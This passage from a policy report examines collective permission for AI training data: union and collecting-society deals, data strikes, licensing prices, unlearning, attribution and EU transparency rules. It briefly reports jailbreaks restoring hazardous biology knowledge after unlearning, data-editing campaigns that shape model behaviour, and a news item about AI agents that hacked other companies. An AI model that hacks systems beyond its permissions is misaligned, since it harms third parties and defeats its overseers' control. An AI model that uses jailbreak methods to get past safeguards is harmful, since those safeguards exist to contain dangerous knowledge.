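A good answer to one question can partly make up for a bad answer to another. Nobody chose the representatives in the Anthropic settlement, but a judge supervised them and owners had months to opt out. An extended licence relies almost entirely on the right to opt out, so its legitimacy depends on how well it is publicised. Some lawyers raise a more basic objection, that extended licences may interfere with the freedom not to join an association, which the European Convention on Human Rights protects. A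 Danish student thesis, *Det danske aftalelicenssystem i et menneskeretligt folkeretligt og EU retligt perspektiv*, examines this objection and finds that the system's benefits, such as legal certainty and equal treatment, generally outweigh its drawbacks, but that it depends on social conditions other countries may lack.

The mandate a body needs also depends on what it does with its power. Under the Ethovox agreement, SAG-AFTRA set a minimum price and each voice actor could still say no, so a dissenter lost only the freedom to work for less. Under a statutory licence, a dissenter's work goes into the model anyway. A body with a weak mandate can reasonably set a minimum price, but using people's work over their objections needs far better grounds.

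### Evidence that would help to settle the dispute

No vote or survey could persuade someone who holds that only the individual can consent. People who accept that representatives can sometimes consent for others disagree partly about facts that nobody has collected.

The most useful evidence on unions would be a vote on the AI terms alone. A binding vote is unrealistic because the studios would never agree to let members reject every concession and keep every gain. But a union could, at very little cost, add an advisory question to the ratification ballot asking whether members approve of the training terms. If 85% said yes, critics could no longer attribute the ratification result to the health money. If 60% said no, the guild would know its members disliked the terms it had accepted, and could use that figure in the next talks. Union leaders may not want to publish the result, which is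 a reason to ask for it. A poll of abstainers would help too, especially if it separated actors who work under the contract from those who don't.

For extended licences, the key fact is how many outsiders refuse when asked directly. *ECL as a solution for training of AI* (2024), a set of seminar slides, lists low levels of opting out as a feature of the Nordic system. But that system grew up around uses such as broadcasting and photocopying, where few authors had much to lose, and we would expect a low rate whether outsiders approve of the licence or have never heard of it. A society with 3,000 traceable outsiders could test which is true by publicising the licence to all of them in the usual way and also sending 300, chosen at random, a simple form for refusing. If 3% of the 300 and 1% of the rest opt out, silence mostly means acceptance. If 40% of the 300 opt out and the rate among the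 rest is still 1%, most of the objectors among the rest didn't know they had a choice.

Surveying non-members would test the claim that a society's members speak for them. The British and Australian surveys of writers polled members of ALCS and the Australian Society of Authors, so they can't show what non-members want. A society seeking approval for an extended licence could put the same questions to both groups, and a government could refuse approval if non-members were much more hostile to training than members. The survey would miss authors who can't be traced, and an extended licence is mainly for them. The best available evidence of their views would come from similar people, such as writers the society found only after a long search.

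## Whether acting together has won better terms

So far, most of the licensing money has gone to large companies that negotiated for themselves. Denmark's news publishers, who bargain almost as one, haven't persuaded OpenAI to pay them anything. Supporters of collective consent expect people who act together to get terms that none of them could get alone, but even a group with a sound mandate can win nothing, because a developer may decide not to use its members' work.

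### Why one refusal costs a developer almost nothing

Competition between sellers pushes the price of easily copied information towards zero, which is the starting point of the case that Vincent and colleagues make for bargaining together. Suppose fifty freelancers have each written a report on the same council election. If one asks $100, another will offer hers for $90, and the undercutting can go on until the developer pays next to nothing. If none of the fifty will sell for less than $50, the developer has to pay or go without. (In the United States the fifty would probably be breaking competition law.)

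Vincent and colleagues want trusted representatives to hold such material and release it on negotiated terms. They also want producers to block other ways to get the same content, because a buyer who can get it for free has no reason to negotiate. Better estimates of what data is worth would help a group recognise a good offer, but *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they wouldn't remove the imbalance of power.

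A larger group can do more damage by refusing. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that a model's performance typically improves as a power of the amount of training data, with an exponent between 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose that a model's errors follow this rule with an exponent of 0.3. A model trained on half as much text would then make 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as many errors. For a developer with 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives these results:

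| Text withheld | Rise in errors |
|---|---|
| One novel of 130,000 tokens | 0.0000003% |
| 1% of all the text | 0.3% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 23% |

The calculation assumes that all text is equally useful and that the developer can't replace what it loses, but experiments suggest that replacement is often easy.

### Experiments on withholding text

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a partial refusal. They took FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and removed every website that disallowed AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the collection by 8%. They then trained small language models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens from either the full or the reduced collection.

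The refusals made little difference to the models' general knowledge. Across ten standard tests, the model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5 and the one trained on the reduced collection averaged 42.8. To simulate a refusal by the whole news industry, the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, about another 4% of the text, and the average was 42.6.

News is easy to replace partly because other websites republish it. After the researchers removed the websites that refused, the share of documents with a passage matching a New York Times article fell by only about a quarter. If a newspaper blocks crawlers, its articles can therefore still be collected from websites that copy them, unless those websites block crawlers too.

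Medical text was harder to replace. Fan and colleagues took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens that excluded the refusing websites, and trained it on a final 100 billion tokens. When these included the medical websites that had refused, the model's score rose from 61.4 to 63.0 on questions about biomedical research and from 44.5 to 46.9 on health and science claims. These gains are small, and other scores in the same experiment moved by about a point for no clear reason. Still, they suggest that a few medical publishers acting together could have more leverage than a much larger group of newspapers.

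The experiment probably understates how much a refusal would hurt the largest developers. Every model trained from scratch got 100 billion tokens, whichever collection it used, so other text replaced the missing pages. A developer that already trains on most of the public web has less text left to replace them with. The models were also very small by current standards. Fan and colleagues never removed enough text to lower general performance, so their results show only that the threshold for a small model is above 12% of the text.

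### Experiments on altering data

People can also change their data instead of withholding it, which can take far fewer people. Suppose a recruitment website trains software to sort a million CVs, and 500 applicants (0.05%) add the same unusual phrase beside the job category they want. If nobody else uses the phrase, the software may learn to connect it with that category.

Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, studied a real campaign of this kind, in which the Pro-Animal Wikipedians made 125 edits to 115 Wikipedia articles. The edits added sourced facts about animal welfare to pages on supermarkets, restaurants and politicians. The researchers briefly trained a small Llama model further on 118 of these passages and 118 unrelated ones, and repeated this five times with the documents in a different order each time. For questions about animal welfare, the ten most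 influential documents came from the campaign every time. For other questions about the same companies, about half did, as chance would predict.

They also trained one model on the edits alone and another on the unrelated text alone. The model trained on the edits had a perplexity of 8.4 on animal welfare text, against 12.4 for the other. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.)

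The experiments by Brazilek and colleagues do not fully support their conclusion that a small editing campaign measurably shapes how language models handle its topics. The edits made up half of the documents in the main test, but in ordinary training they would be a tiny fraction of trillions of tokens, even if developers give Wikipedia extra weight. The comparison text had nothing to do with animal welfare, so any writing on the subject might have had the same effect. The three researchers, one of whom belongs to the campaign, also measured how well the model predicted text, not what a chatbot tells its users.

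Coordination is a further difficulty. *Sync or Sink* (Karan and Vincent, 2025) examined what happens when members carry out the plan inaccurately or several groups act at once. In some of its scenarios, coordination errors cut a group's success rate from 100% to just under 60%. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on each group's influence that the group can calculate while knowing only part of what the others are doing. The paper checked these limits on simulated smart-city data and altered census data. Its experiments used classifiers, which sort cases into categories, so the results may not carry over to chatbots.

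Altering data gives a group some influence over a model, but no obvious way to use that influence to win a contract. Withholding data is closer to a strike. According to *Data Leverage* (2020), an early framework for such tactics, the success of a "data strike" depends on whether the law forces companies to retrain or delete their models regularly. Without such a law, a strike affects only the next model, and only if the developer hasn't kept a copy of the data.

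### What large companies got alone

The biggest rightsholders have won deals without a strike. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024 worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. Tobitt (2026) reported in *News Corp CEO Robert Thomson warns AI companies scraping without paying* that Meta will pay the company up to $50 million a year for at least three years. Meta can use current articles in its AI products and the archives for training, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp*.

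The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, then signed a licensing deal with Amazon in May 2025. CJR's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025) puts the Amazon deal at $20 million to $25 million a year. The deal lets Amazon train on the newspaper's articles and show summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*).

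In music, SourceAudio licensed songs to ElevenLabs and Music.AI in a deal worth about $10 million over several years, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. Universal Music and Warner Music sued the makers of AI song generators, then settled by agreeing licences, Universal with Udio in October 2025 and Warner with Suno a month later. Prices for ordinary material are much lower. Freepik, a stock image company, licensed about 200 million images for two to four cents each.

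Hardly any of the money from AI data deals visibly reaches the people who made the work. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 publicly known deals, of which only 16 disclosed an amount and only six promised creators a share. The paper counts $677.3 million in disclosed payments and says that creators' royalties round to almost zero. But the only royalty in that total is $2,500, which looks like one HarperCollins author's half of the fee for one book. Actual royalties are probably higher, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

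One exception is Le Monde, where journalists get 25% of the French newspaper's revenue from its AI deals. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas credit this to union leverage. French law presumably helped too, since it entitles journalists to a fair share of what platforms pay for press publishers' rights. The newspaper negotiated the licence and the union won a share of the proceeds, whereas the screenwriters' guild got only a meeting.

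News Corp already controls the work of thousands of journalists through employment contracts, so its success doesn't show that pooling is pointless. A society of freelancers would have to build that scale. Some individual video makers have also sold unpublished footage without a group, for $1 to $4 a minute. Developers couldn't scrape the footage, so they had to buy it.

### Denmark's united publishers

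Denmark comes closest to testing whether organisation alone wins better terms. The Danish Press Publications' Collective Management Organisation (DPCMO) represents 99% of the country's news industry, including public broadcasters. It began in 2021 with licences for search engines, social media and news apps, and its mandate expanded in May 2024 to cover data mining by AI companies, according to its director, Rønde (2025).

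The society soon reached interim agreements with search engines, including Google and Microsoft's Bing, for the extracts they show in results. The Reuters Institute reports that these aren't final because Google disputes what the content is worth.

OpenAI wouldn't negotiate. In February 2025 the culture minister appointed a mediator, who stepped down after the company refused to take part. The society announced in July 2025 that it was suing (Kroet, 2025) and set out its case in February 2026. Rønde (2026) argues in *A united Danish media industry takes OpenAI to court* that OpenAI trained on Danish articles until at least the summer of 2024. Denmark adopted the EU's opt-out exception for data mining only in the summer of 2023, and publishers had no chance to refuse until about then. Rønde told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI and Google don't dispute having trained on the articles but won't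 pay.

The society has announced one AI licence, with ProRata, on much the same terms as ProRata's American deal. Publishers opt in and share half of the revenue, which in this case comes from advertising, according to PPA's *AI firm ProRata strikes licensing agreement with publishers*.

Negotiating as a group may have cost the largest Danish publisher money. Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. No Danish publisher has a deal with OpenAI. A small local newspaper lost nothing by staying in the group, because OpenAI would probably never have approached it.

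Publishers' societies elsewhere have also done better with search engines. After several years of talks, Microsoft agreed to pay a French society for press content that Bing displayed between 2019 and 2024, according to CEPIC's *DVP announces the signing of its first agreement with Microsoft* (2025). The agreement rests on a right that the EU's 2019 copyright directive gave press publishers over online uses of their articles. Microsoft will also pay a Baltic society for content in Bing, according to ERR News' *Microsoft to pay Estonian media for content used in AI-powered search engine*. Publishers had a stronger bargaining position in these talks than they have over training, where developers dispute that they need permission.

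British publishers chose a looser arrangement. The BBC, the Financial Times, The Guardian and others launched the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR) in February 2026, and more than 40 new members, including The New York Times, had joined by October. SPUR works on common technical standards and licensing terms, but it doesn't sell licences, and members can make their own deals. This avoids Denmark's problem, since no member has to turn down an offer for the sake of the others, but it also lets a developer pick the publishers it wants.

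### Comparing the terms

| Deal | Who bargained | Known payment | What the buyer got |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and Meta | One company | Up to $50 million a year | Current articles in AI products, archives for training |
| New York Times and Amazon | One company | $20–25 million a year | Summaries and excerpts in products, and training |
| HarperCollins and an AI company | The publisher, with each author free to refuse | $5,000 a book, half to the author | Training for three years |
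| Danish publishers and ProRata | A collecting society | Half of advertising revenue, divided by citations | Use in answers |
| Danish publishers and OpenAI | A collecting society | Nothing so far | No licence |
| Internet Licensing Collective and Yahoo | A collective | An undisclosed share of revenue | Use in answers |
| SAG-AFTRA and Ethovox | The union, with each performer free to refuse | At least $563 for the first hour, plus a share of revenue | Training of a general voice model |
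| Writers Guild and the studios | The union | No fee for training | Studios may still license scripts, but must notify the guild of some deals |
| Anthropic book settlement | Representatives whom a court appointed | About $3,127 per claimed book | Release of past claims, no licence |

The figures in the payment column can't be compared directly because the buyers got very different things. The New York Times publishes roughly 47 million tokens a year, judging by the 316,000 years it would need to write Llama 3's training text. If Amazon paid only for each year's new articles, it would be paying 42 to 53 cents a token, while HarperCollins's price for a book of 130,000 tokens is under 4 cents a token. Amazon probably isn't paying ten times as much for the text alone, because it also gets the right to show today's news to Alexa's users, which an old nonfiction book can't provide.

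Secrecy makes the comparison even less reliable. Companies tend to announce deals they are proud of, and failed talks rarely make the news, so the public figures may overstate what both single sellers and groups usually get. Nobody knows what the Ethovox performers or the authors in the Anthropic settlement would have got alone, although most of those authors would probably have got nothing. The comparison does show that groups have won money or control from developers that needed something from them, such as new recordings, current news or an end to a lawsuit. None of the groups in the table has sold a large developer permission to train a general model on work the developer could already copy.

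### Lawsuits or organisation

Fear of lawsuits may explain the payments better than collective organising does. The largest known payment to authors came from a lawsuit over piracy. Brazil's Folha newspaper settled its case against OpenAI by signing an agreement with the company (Tobitt, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, 2026). Jia and colleagues mark four of their 73 deals as under litigation. UTS's *AI's news coup* raised the possibility in 2024 that some news deals were only payments to avoid copyright suits. News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, made the threat of suing explicit: "if you're stealing our stuff we are going to sue you".

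The timing of one deal makes it less clear that copyright suits won publishers better terms. The Associated Press signed with OpenAI in July 2023, five months before The New York Times became the first publisher to sue the company. OpenAI may already have feared lawsuits, or it may have wanted reliable news and good relations with publishers. Actors won their terms on digital replicas through a strike, and copyright suits can't explain those terms because actors don't usually own the films they appear in.

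Acting together also helps people who could not afford to sue alone. Most news publishers lack the means for either a formal deal or a lawsuit, as CJR notes. A class action started by three authors benefited hundreds of thousands of book copyright owners. In Germany, the music society GEMA sued the song generator Suno, and a Munich court ruled that Suno had unlawfully used protected music to develop its technology, as Elkjær (2026) reported in *Tysk AI-dom vækker dansk begejstring*. A songwriter could hardly have fought that case alone. If the ruling stands, GEMA will negotiate from a much stronger position than Denmark's publishers have had so far.

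Groups without an enforceable right have won little for past training. In Denmark, even a group representing 99% of the industry couldn't make OpenAI attend mediation. An English-language group that covered as much of its industry might do better, because Danish is a small language. The legal threat to AI companies could also shrink. In September 2026 the US Justice Department told a New York court that AI training is fair use (Constantin, 2026, *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*). Later that month an appeal court ruled against ROSS, the legal search start-up, so American law could still go either way.

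The deals that publishers signed in 2023 and 2024 will be a better test when they come up for renewal. If American courts have approved training by then and the fees for archives collapse, fear of lawsuits was probably keeping them up. If developers still pay similar amounts, they were mostly buying the content itself.

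## How far collective permission fits the way models are trained

When a licence runs out, a publisher can stop supplying new articles, but the developer still has a model trained on the old ones. A radio station whose licence runs out stops playing the songs. A union or collecting society can therefore constrain a developer only if it can control what happens to a finished model and can find out if the developer breaks the terms.

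### Withdrawing permission after training

An end date in a training licence can mean at least three things:

- The developer may not use the works to train any new model, but it keeps selling the ones it has.
- The developer must retrain its model without the works. A single training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, so few developers would promise this to one publisher.
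- The developer must stop offering the model. Replica Studios' three-year limit would have worked this way unless the performers renewed their permission.

Withdrawing a model from sale may cost a developer less than it seems, because developers replace models quickly. OpenAI took GPT-4 out of ChatGPT in April 2025, about two years after its release. A society could probably get a developer to agree to retire a model after three or four years without giving up much in return. This wouldn't work if the developer had published the model's weights.

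Unlearning would make withdrawal much cheaper if it worked reliably. In a simple version, the developer adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting the unwanted text, while training it on other text to limit the damage to its general performance.

Diamant and colleagues tested five unlearning methods on two small open models. They tried to remove dangerous knowledge about biology and hacking, but removing novels probably poses similar difficulties. One of the models, a version of Meta's Llama 3, answered 69% of the dangerous biology questions correctly before unlearning. After one method, simNPO, it scored 26%, about what guessing among four options would give. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, raised the score to 60%.

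A method called RMU withstood the jailbreaks far better, with a score of 28%. But it also cut the model's score for knowledge of harmless biology close to the target from 100% to 26%. A developer that used RMU to remove one toxicology journal might lose much of what its model knew about toxicology.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that existing unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge instead of removing it, and that a little further training can quickly bring it back. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), even harmless training data can have this effect, especially if its syntax resembles that of the text the model was meant to forget. Hiding may be enough for a novelist who only fears that a chatbot will recite her book, but it doesn't help one who objects to her book having been used to build the chatbot.

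Developers could instead prepare for withdrawal before they start training. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, suggest saving copies of the model throughout the run. A developer that loses permission for a source can then return to the last copy saved before that source was used and continue training without it. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, the medical websites came in during the last 100 billion of 1.7 trillion tokens, so removing them would mean repeating about 6% of the run. If the developer had mixed them in from the beginning, it would have to start again. A society could therefore require in the licence that its members' works go in last.

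The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, tried another design in 2025 with FlexOlmo. Each data owner trains a separate module that the operator can later switch off. No leading developer seems to build its main models this way.

### Working out what each contribution is worth

Attribution estimates how much particular data contributed to a model or its output, so a society could use it to pay members according to their influence. Data Shapley, a method from game theory, has the best theoretical justification. It pays each contributor the average amount its data adds across every order in which the contributors could have joined.

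Suppose a developer earns an extra $100,000 a year by training on two newspapers and a medical journal. Either newspaper alone would bring in $60,000, and the journal alone $30,000. The newspapers cover the same events, so together they would bring in only $70,000, while one newspaper and the journal would bring in $90,000.

| Order of joining | Newspaper A adds | Newspaper B adds | Journal adds |
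|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, journal | $60,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| A, journal, B | $60,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| B, A, journal | $10,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| B, journal, A | $10,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Journal, A, B | $60,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Journal, B, A | $10,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Average | $35,000 | $35,000 | $30,000 |

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) gives the general formula for dividing a model's value among data contributors. With n contributors, contributor i receives the sum, over every group S that leaves i out, of |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)], where V(S) is the value of a model trained on group S's data. The payments add up to the whole value, equal contributors get equal amounts, and a contributor that adds no value gets nothing.

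The example also shows why the newspapers gain from bargaining together. The developer loses $10,000 if only one of them refuses, but it loses $70,000 if both do, and that $70,000 equals their combined Shapley payment.

Finding V is difficult because it requires evaluating every possible combination of contributors. Three contributors have eight combinations, and twenty have more than a million. For 3,000 contributors, roughly the number of brands and publishers in the Internet Licensing Collective, the number of combinations has 904 digits. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* reduces the work by sampling 64 random orders and using small stand-in models, but 3,000 contributors could still require up to 192,000 evaluations. For image generators, *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) describes the computation as prohibitive even with sampling, and proposes estimating the values without retraining.

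People also have to agree on what counts as value. A poetry collection may add nothing to a model's score on medical questions. If fiction lowers the scores, as it seemed to in the Norwegian study, a strict Shapley split could give novelists a negative payment.

Methods that need less computation use gradients, the changes to the weights that a piece of text would cause in training. If a training passage and a new output would change the weights in similar ways, the passage gets credit for the output. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* notes that researchers have proposed such methods for smaller language models, but that there are doubts about what they measure. One weakness is that a passage the model has already learned well barely changes the weights, so it can get little credit even if the model relies on it.

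A developer could exploit this to pay authors less. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model on 20 out-of-copyright books and treated 15 of them as having authors to pay. They then trained the model further on those 15 books and used unlearning on the other five. Under TRAK, a common attribution method, the authors' share of each dollar fell from 72 cents to 26. Under another method, LoGra, it fell only to 60 cents. According to an AI judge, the model's output still resembled the authors' books. The researchers did not need access to the attribution method.

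The strongest version of this attack would not be worthwhile for a real developer, because it cut the model's accuracy at predicting the next word of the authors' books from 68% to 48%. Further training on the authors' books alone, which a developer might do for ordinary reasons, cut the authors' pay by 7% to 9%. Results from such a small model may not hold for commercial ones. Still, STIM's songwriters, whose payments depend on Sureel's estimates of influence, have good reason to ask whether those estimates have the same weakness.

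Most contracts avoid the problem by paying for something both sides can count. Ethovox counts hours of audio, HarperCollins counted titles, and Le Monde gives its journalists a fixed share. Training the model further doesn't change any of these. The question of influence hardly arises when developers commission new material. Mercor, which connects AI developers with experts, charges for the experts' work by the hour, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas.

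Shapley values could still help to divide money between a few broad categories. Five categories, such as news, books, journals, lyrics and subtitles, have only 32 combinations, which researchers could test on small models. Each category's money could then be divided among its works by length.

### The people nobody represents

Even if every union and society licensed its members' work, most training text would still be used without permission. News publishers and the websites that refused AI crawlers together supplied only about 12% of the text in Fan and colleagues' experiment. Much of the rest comes from people who run small websites or post on other sites and have no organisation that could license their writing.

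A parliament could cover their copyright with an extended or statutory licence, though not their personal data. Alternatively, the law could change the default. Utsunomiya and colleagues propose that developers treat any content without a machine-readable signal as off limits. Since few website owners change a default, this rule would probably close most of the open web to training, including many pages whose owners wouldn't mind. It would also give developers a strong reason, which they mostly lack today, to buy from bodies that can grant permission in bulk.

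### Models that learn from other models

Even material that a licence covers can reach a new model indirectly. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains another model to imitate them. These answers are synthetic data, meaning text, images or sound that a model has generated. Microsoft trained Phi-4 mostly on synthetic data and described OpenAI's GPT-4 as its teacher.

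Suppose a society licenses 10,000 novels for training one model, which the developer must withdraw after three years. In the second year, the developer uses that model to write a million short stories and trains a successor on them. The developer could argue that the licence doesn't cover the successor because it wasn't trained on the novels, although much of the successor's skill at fiction comes from the members' work. The Hollywood notice clauses, which already exclude models that a studio trains for itself, apparently wouldn't cover the successor either.

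The society could write its licence to cover any model trained on the first model's output, with the same fee and end date. But the licence would bind only the developer that signed it. A rival that buys ordinary access to the first model and uses its answers to train another model has no contract with the society. The developer's terms of use may forbid this, but the developer decides whether to enforce them.

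Synthetic data can't supply facts about new events, such as yesterday's election result. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also think it can't fully replace varied real-world data for unusual cases and new subjects. Groups that keep producing new material are therefore less exposed to distillation than groups with only an archive to sell.

### What a union or society can check

Audit clauses mostly let a group check a company's finances. SAG-AFTRA can have an accountant check Ethovox's revenue, but revenue figures don't show which recordings the engineers used for training. To check that, a union would need a clause that lets an independent expert inspect the list of files in each training run, and the published terms of SAG-AFTRA's AI contracts don't seem to include one.

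The EU's AI Act gives outsiders some information about training data without a contract. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. The template covers public datasets, private data, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The template has fields for the general-purpose models that generated the synthetic data, which could reveal some distillation. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

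Large developers were slow to comply. In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found official summaries for only four models or model families, and none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. All six companies have since published some. By early December the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker that grades the summaries, had found 80 and listed 46 models without one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, while Apertus, an open Swiss model, got A and A+.

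The low grades partly reflect missing details that a rightsholder would need. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that when the lab reviewed the summaries in August, no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template has a field for them. Most developers mentioned Common Crawl without identifying the version, so a website owner can't look up whether a page was in it. Developers report the amount of text in one of three very wide bands. The blogger Maynard points out that the top band, above 10 trillion tokens, contains both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a small open model with three billion weights.

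The template requires even less for licensed data, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. A screenwriter therefore couldn't expect to learn from a summary that her studio had licensed her scripts, so the Writers Guild's right to notice is more useful to her. California also requires developers to describe their training data, but the first disclosures named no specific datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

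The Commission has been able to enforce the EU rules since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that ignores repeated requests risks a fine, and fines for breaking the rules can reach 3% of annual turnover.

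The EU does not seem to have fined any company over a training summary so far. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* reports that the formal investigations of the two companies expected this month concern AI agents that hacked other companies, not training data (Stanciuc, 2026). The evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). But any person or organisation can now complain to the EU's AI Office, so a collecting society could report a missing summary on behalf of thousands of members.

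A group can also test the model itself. Membership inference checks whether a model predicts a passage unusually well, which suggests that the developer trained on it. Duan, Suri and colleagues found in 2024 that such tests were barely more accurate than guessing on large language models. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues had somewhat more success that year by planting made-up sentences. When they repeated one 1,000 times in a book, their test could tell it from an unseen sentence about three times in four. A society could spread the same planted sentence across thousands of members' works, which no single author could do, but developers routinely delete repeated text.

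Lawsuits have produced much better evidence. No audit clause, public summary or test has identified as many works as the Anthropic settlement's list of books, which came out of a court case about particular pirated files.

### Whether a later licence can repair unlawful training

Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that nothing a developer does to a finished model can undo unlawful training. Under copyright law, they say, unauthorised copying is complete as soon as the developer saves the file, so deleting it later does not undo the infringement. The weights may also count as a copy if someone can extract the text from them. And even if unlearning perfectly removed the data's influence from the model, the developer would keep the head start it got from the data. They want developers to get permission before training, through data trusts or collecting societies that charge one standard fee.

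Their paper is about technical repairs such as unlearning and output filters, but its reasoning also applies to a licence that a developer buys after copying the data. Permission for future use doesn't make the earlier copying lawful. Regulators can also act against the model itself. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo storage company Everalbum delete face recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent.

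Developers can reply that there was nothing unlawful to repair. Judge Alsup's fair use ruling supports them, as does *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), although some of its views on training are provisional. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta paid for, adds that copyright still protects authors against what a trained model produces. That protection helps an author whose sentences a chatbot repeats, but not one who loses sales to AI-generated books that copy nothing.

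Courts have also disagreed about whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London decided that the weights of Stability AI's image generator were not a copy of Getty's photographs. A week later a Munich court decided that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics.

Even if a licence can't make past copying lawful, the people it wronged can forgive it. The Anthropic settlement did this by releasing claims about the listed books. But each owner can usually give up only her own claim. In *Davis v. Blige* (2007), a federal appeal court in New York held that one co-owner of a song can't use a backdated licence to cancel another's claim. A collecting society with a mandate to license future uses may therefore have no power to forgive past ones, and should ask its members for that power separately.

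Under data protection law, consent must come before the processing that relies on it. If someone who wrote a forum post about an illness consents next year, that consent can cover later training runs but not earlier ones.

### How each mechanism copes

| Mechanism | Withdrawal | Payment | Coverage | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union contract | Only as the contract provides, such as an end date or consent that lapses on a sale | Hours, session fees or a flat share of revenue | People who work for companies that signed | Audits of revenue, and notice of some licences |
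| Voluntary collecting society | Ends retrieval and new training, but rarely affects finished models | A tariff, divided by use, length or estimated influence | Members who agreed | Reports from the buyer |
| Extended licence | An opt-out that mainly affects later models | The same terms as members, if the society finds the owner | Copyright in a whole field, in one country | Reports from the buyer |
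| Statutory licence | None | A royalty set under the law | All works the law covers, but not personal data | Whatever reports the law requires |
| Class settlement | An opt-out until the deadline, with no effect on the model | Usually a fixed sum per work | Works on the agreed list | Evidence from the lawsuit |
| Data trust or cooperative | Stops new access, and can limit later use by contract | Whatever it negotiates, with no known sale for general models | People who joined | Records of access to any data it holds |
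| Community licence | Stops new access to the archive | Often conditions on use instead of money | Material the community holds | Little, once someone has a copy |
| Citizens' assembly | Can change the rules for later models | None unless it makes payment a condition | Potentially everyone in one jurisdiction | Depends on a regulator |
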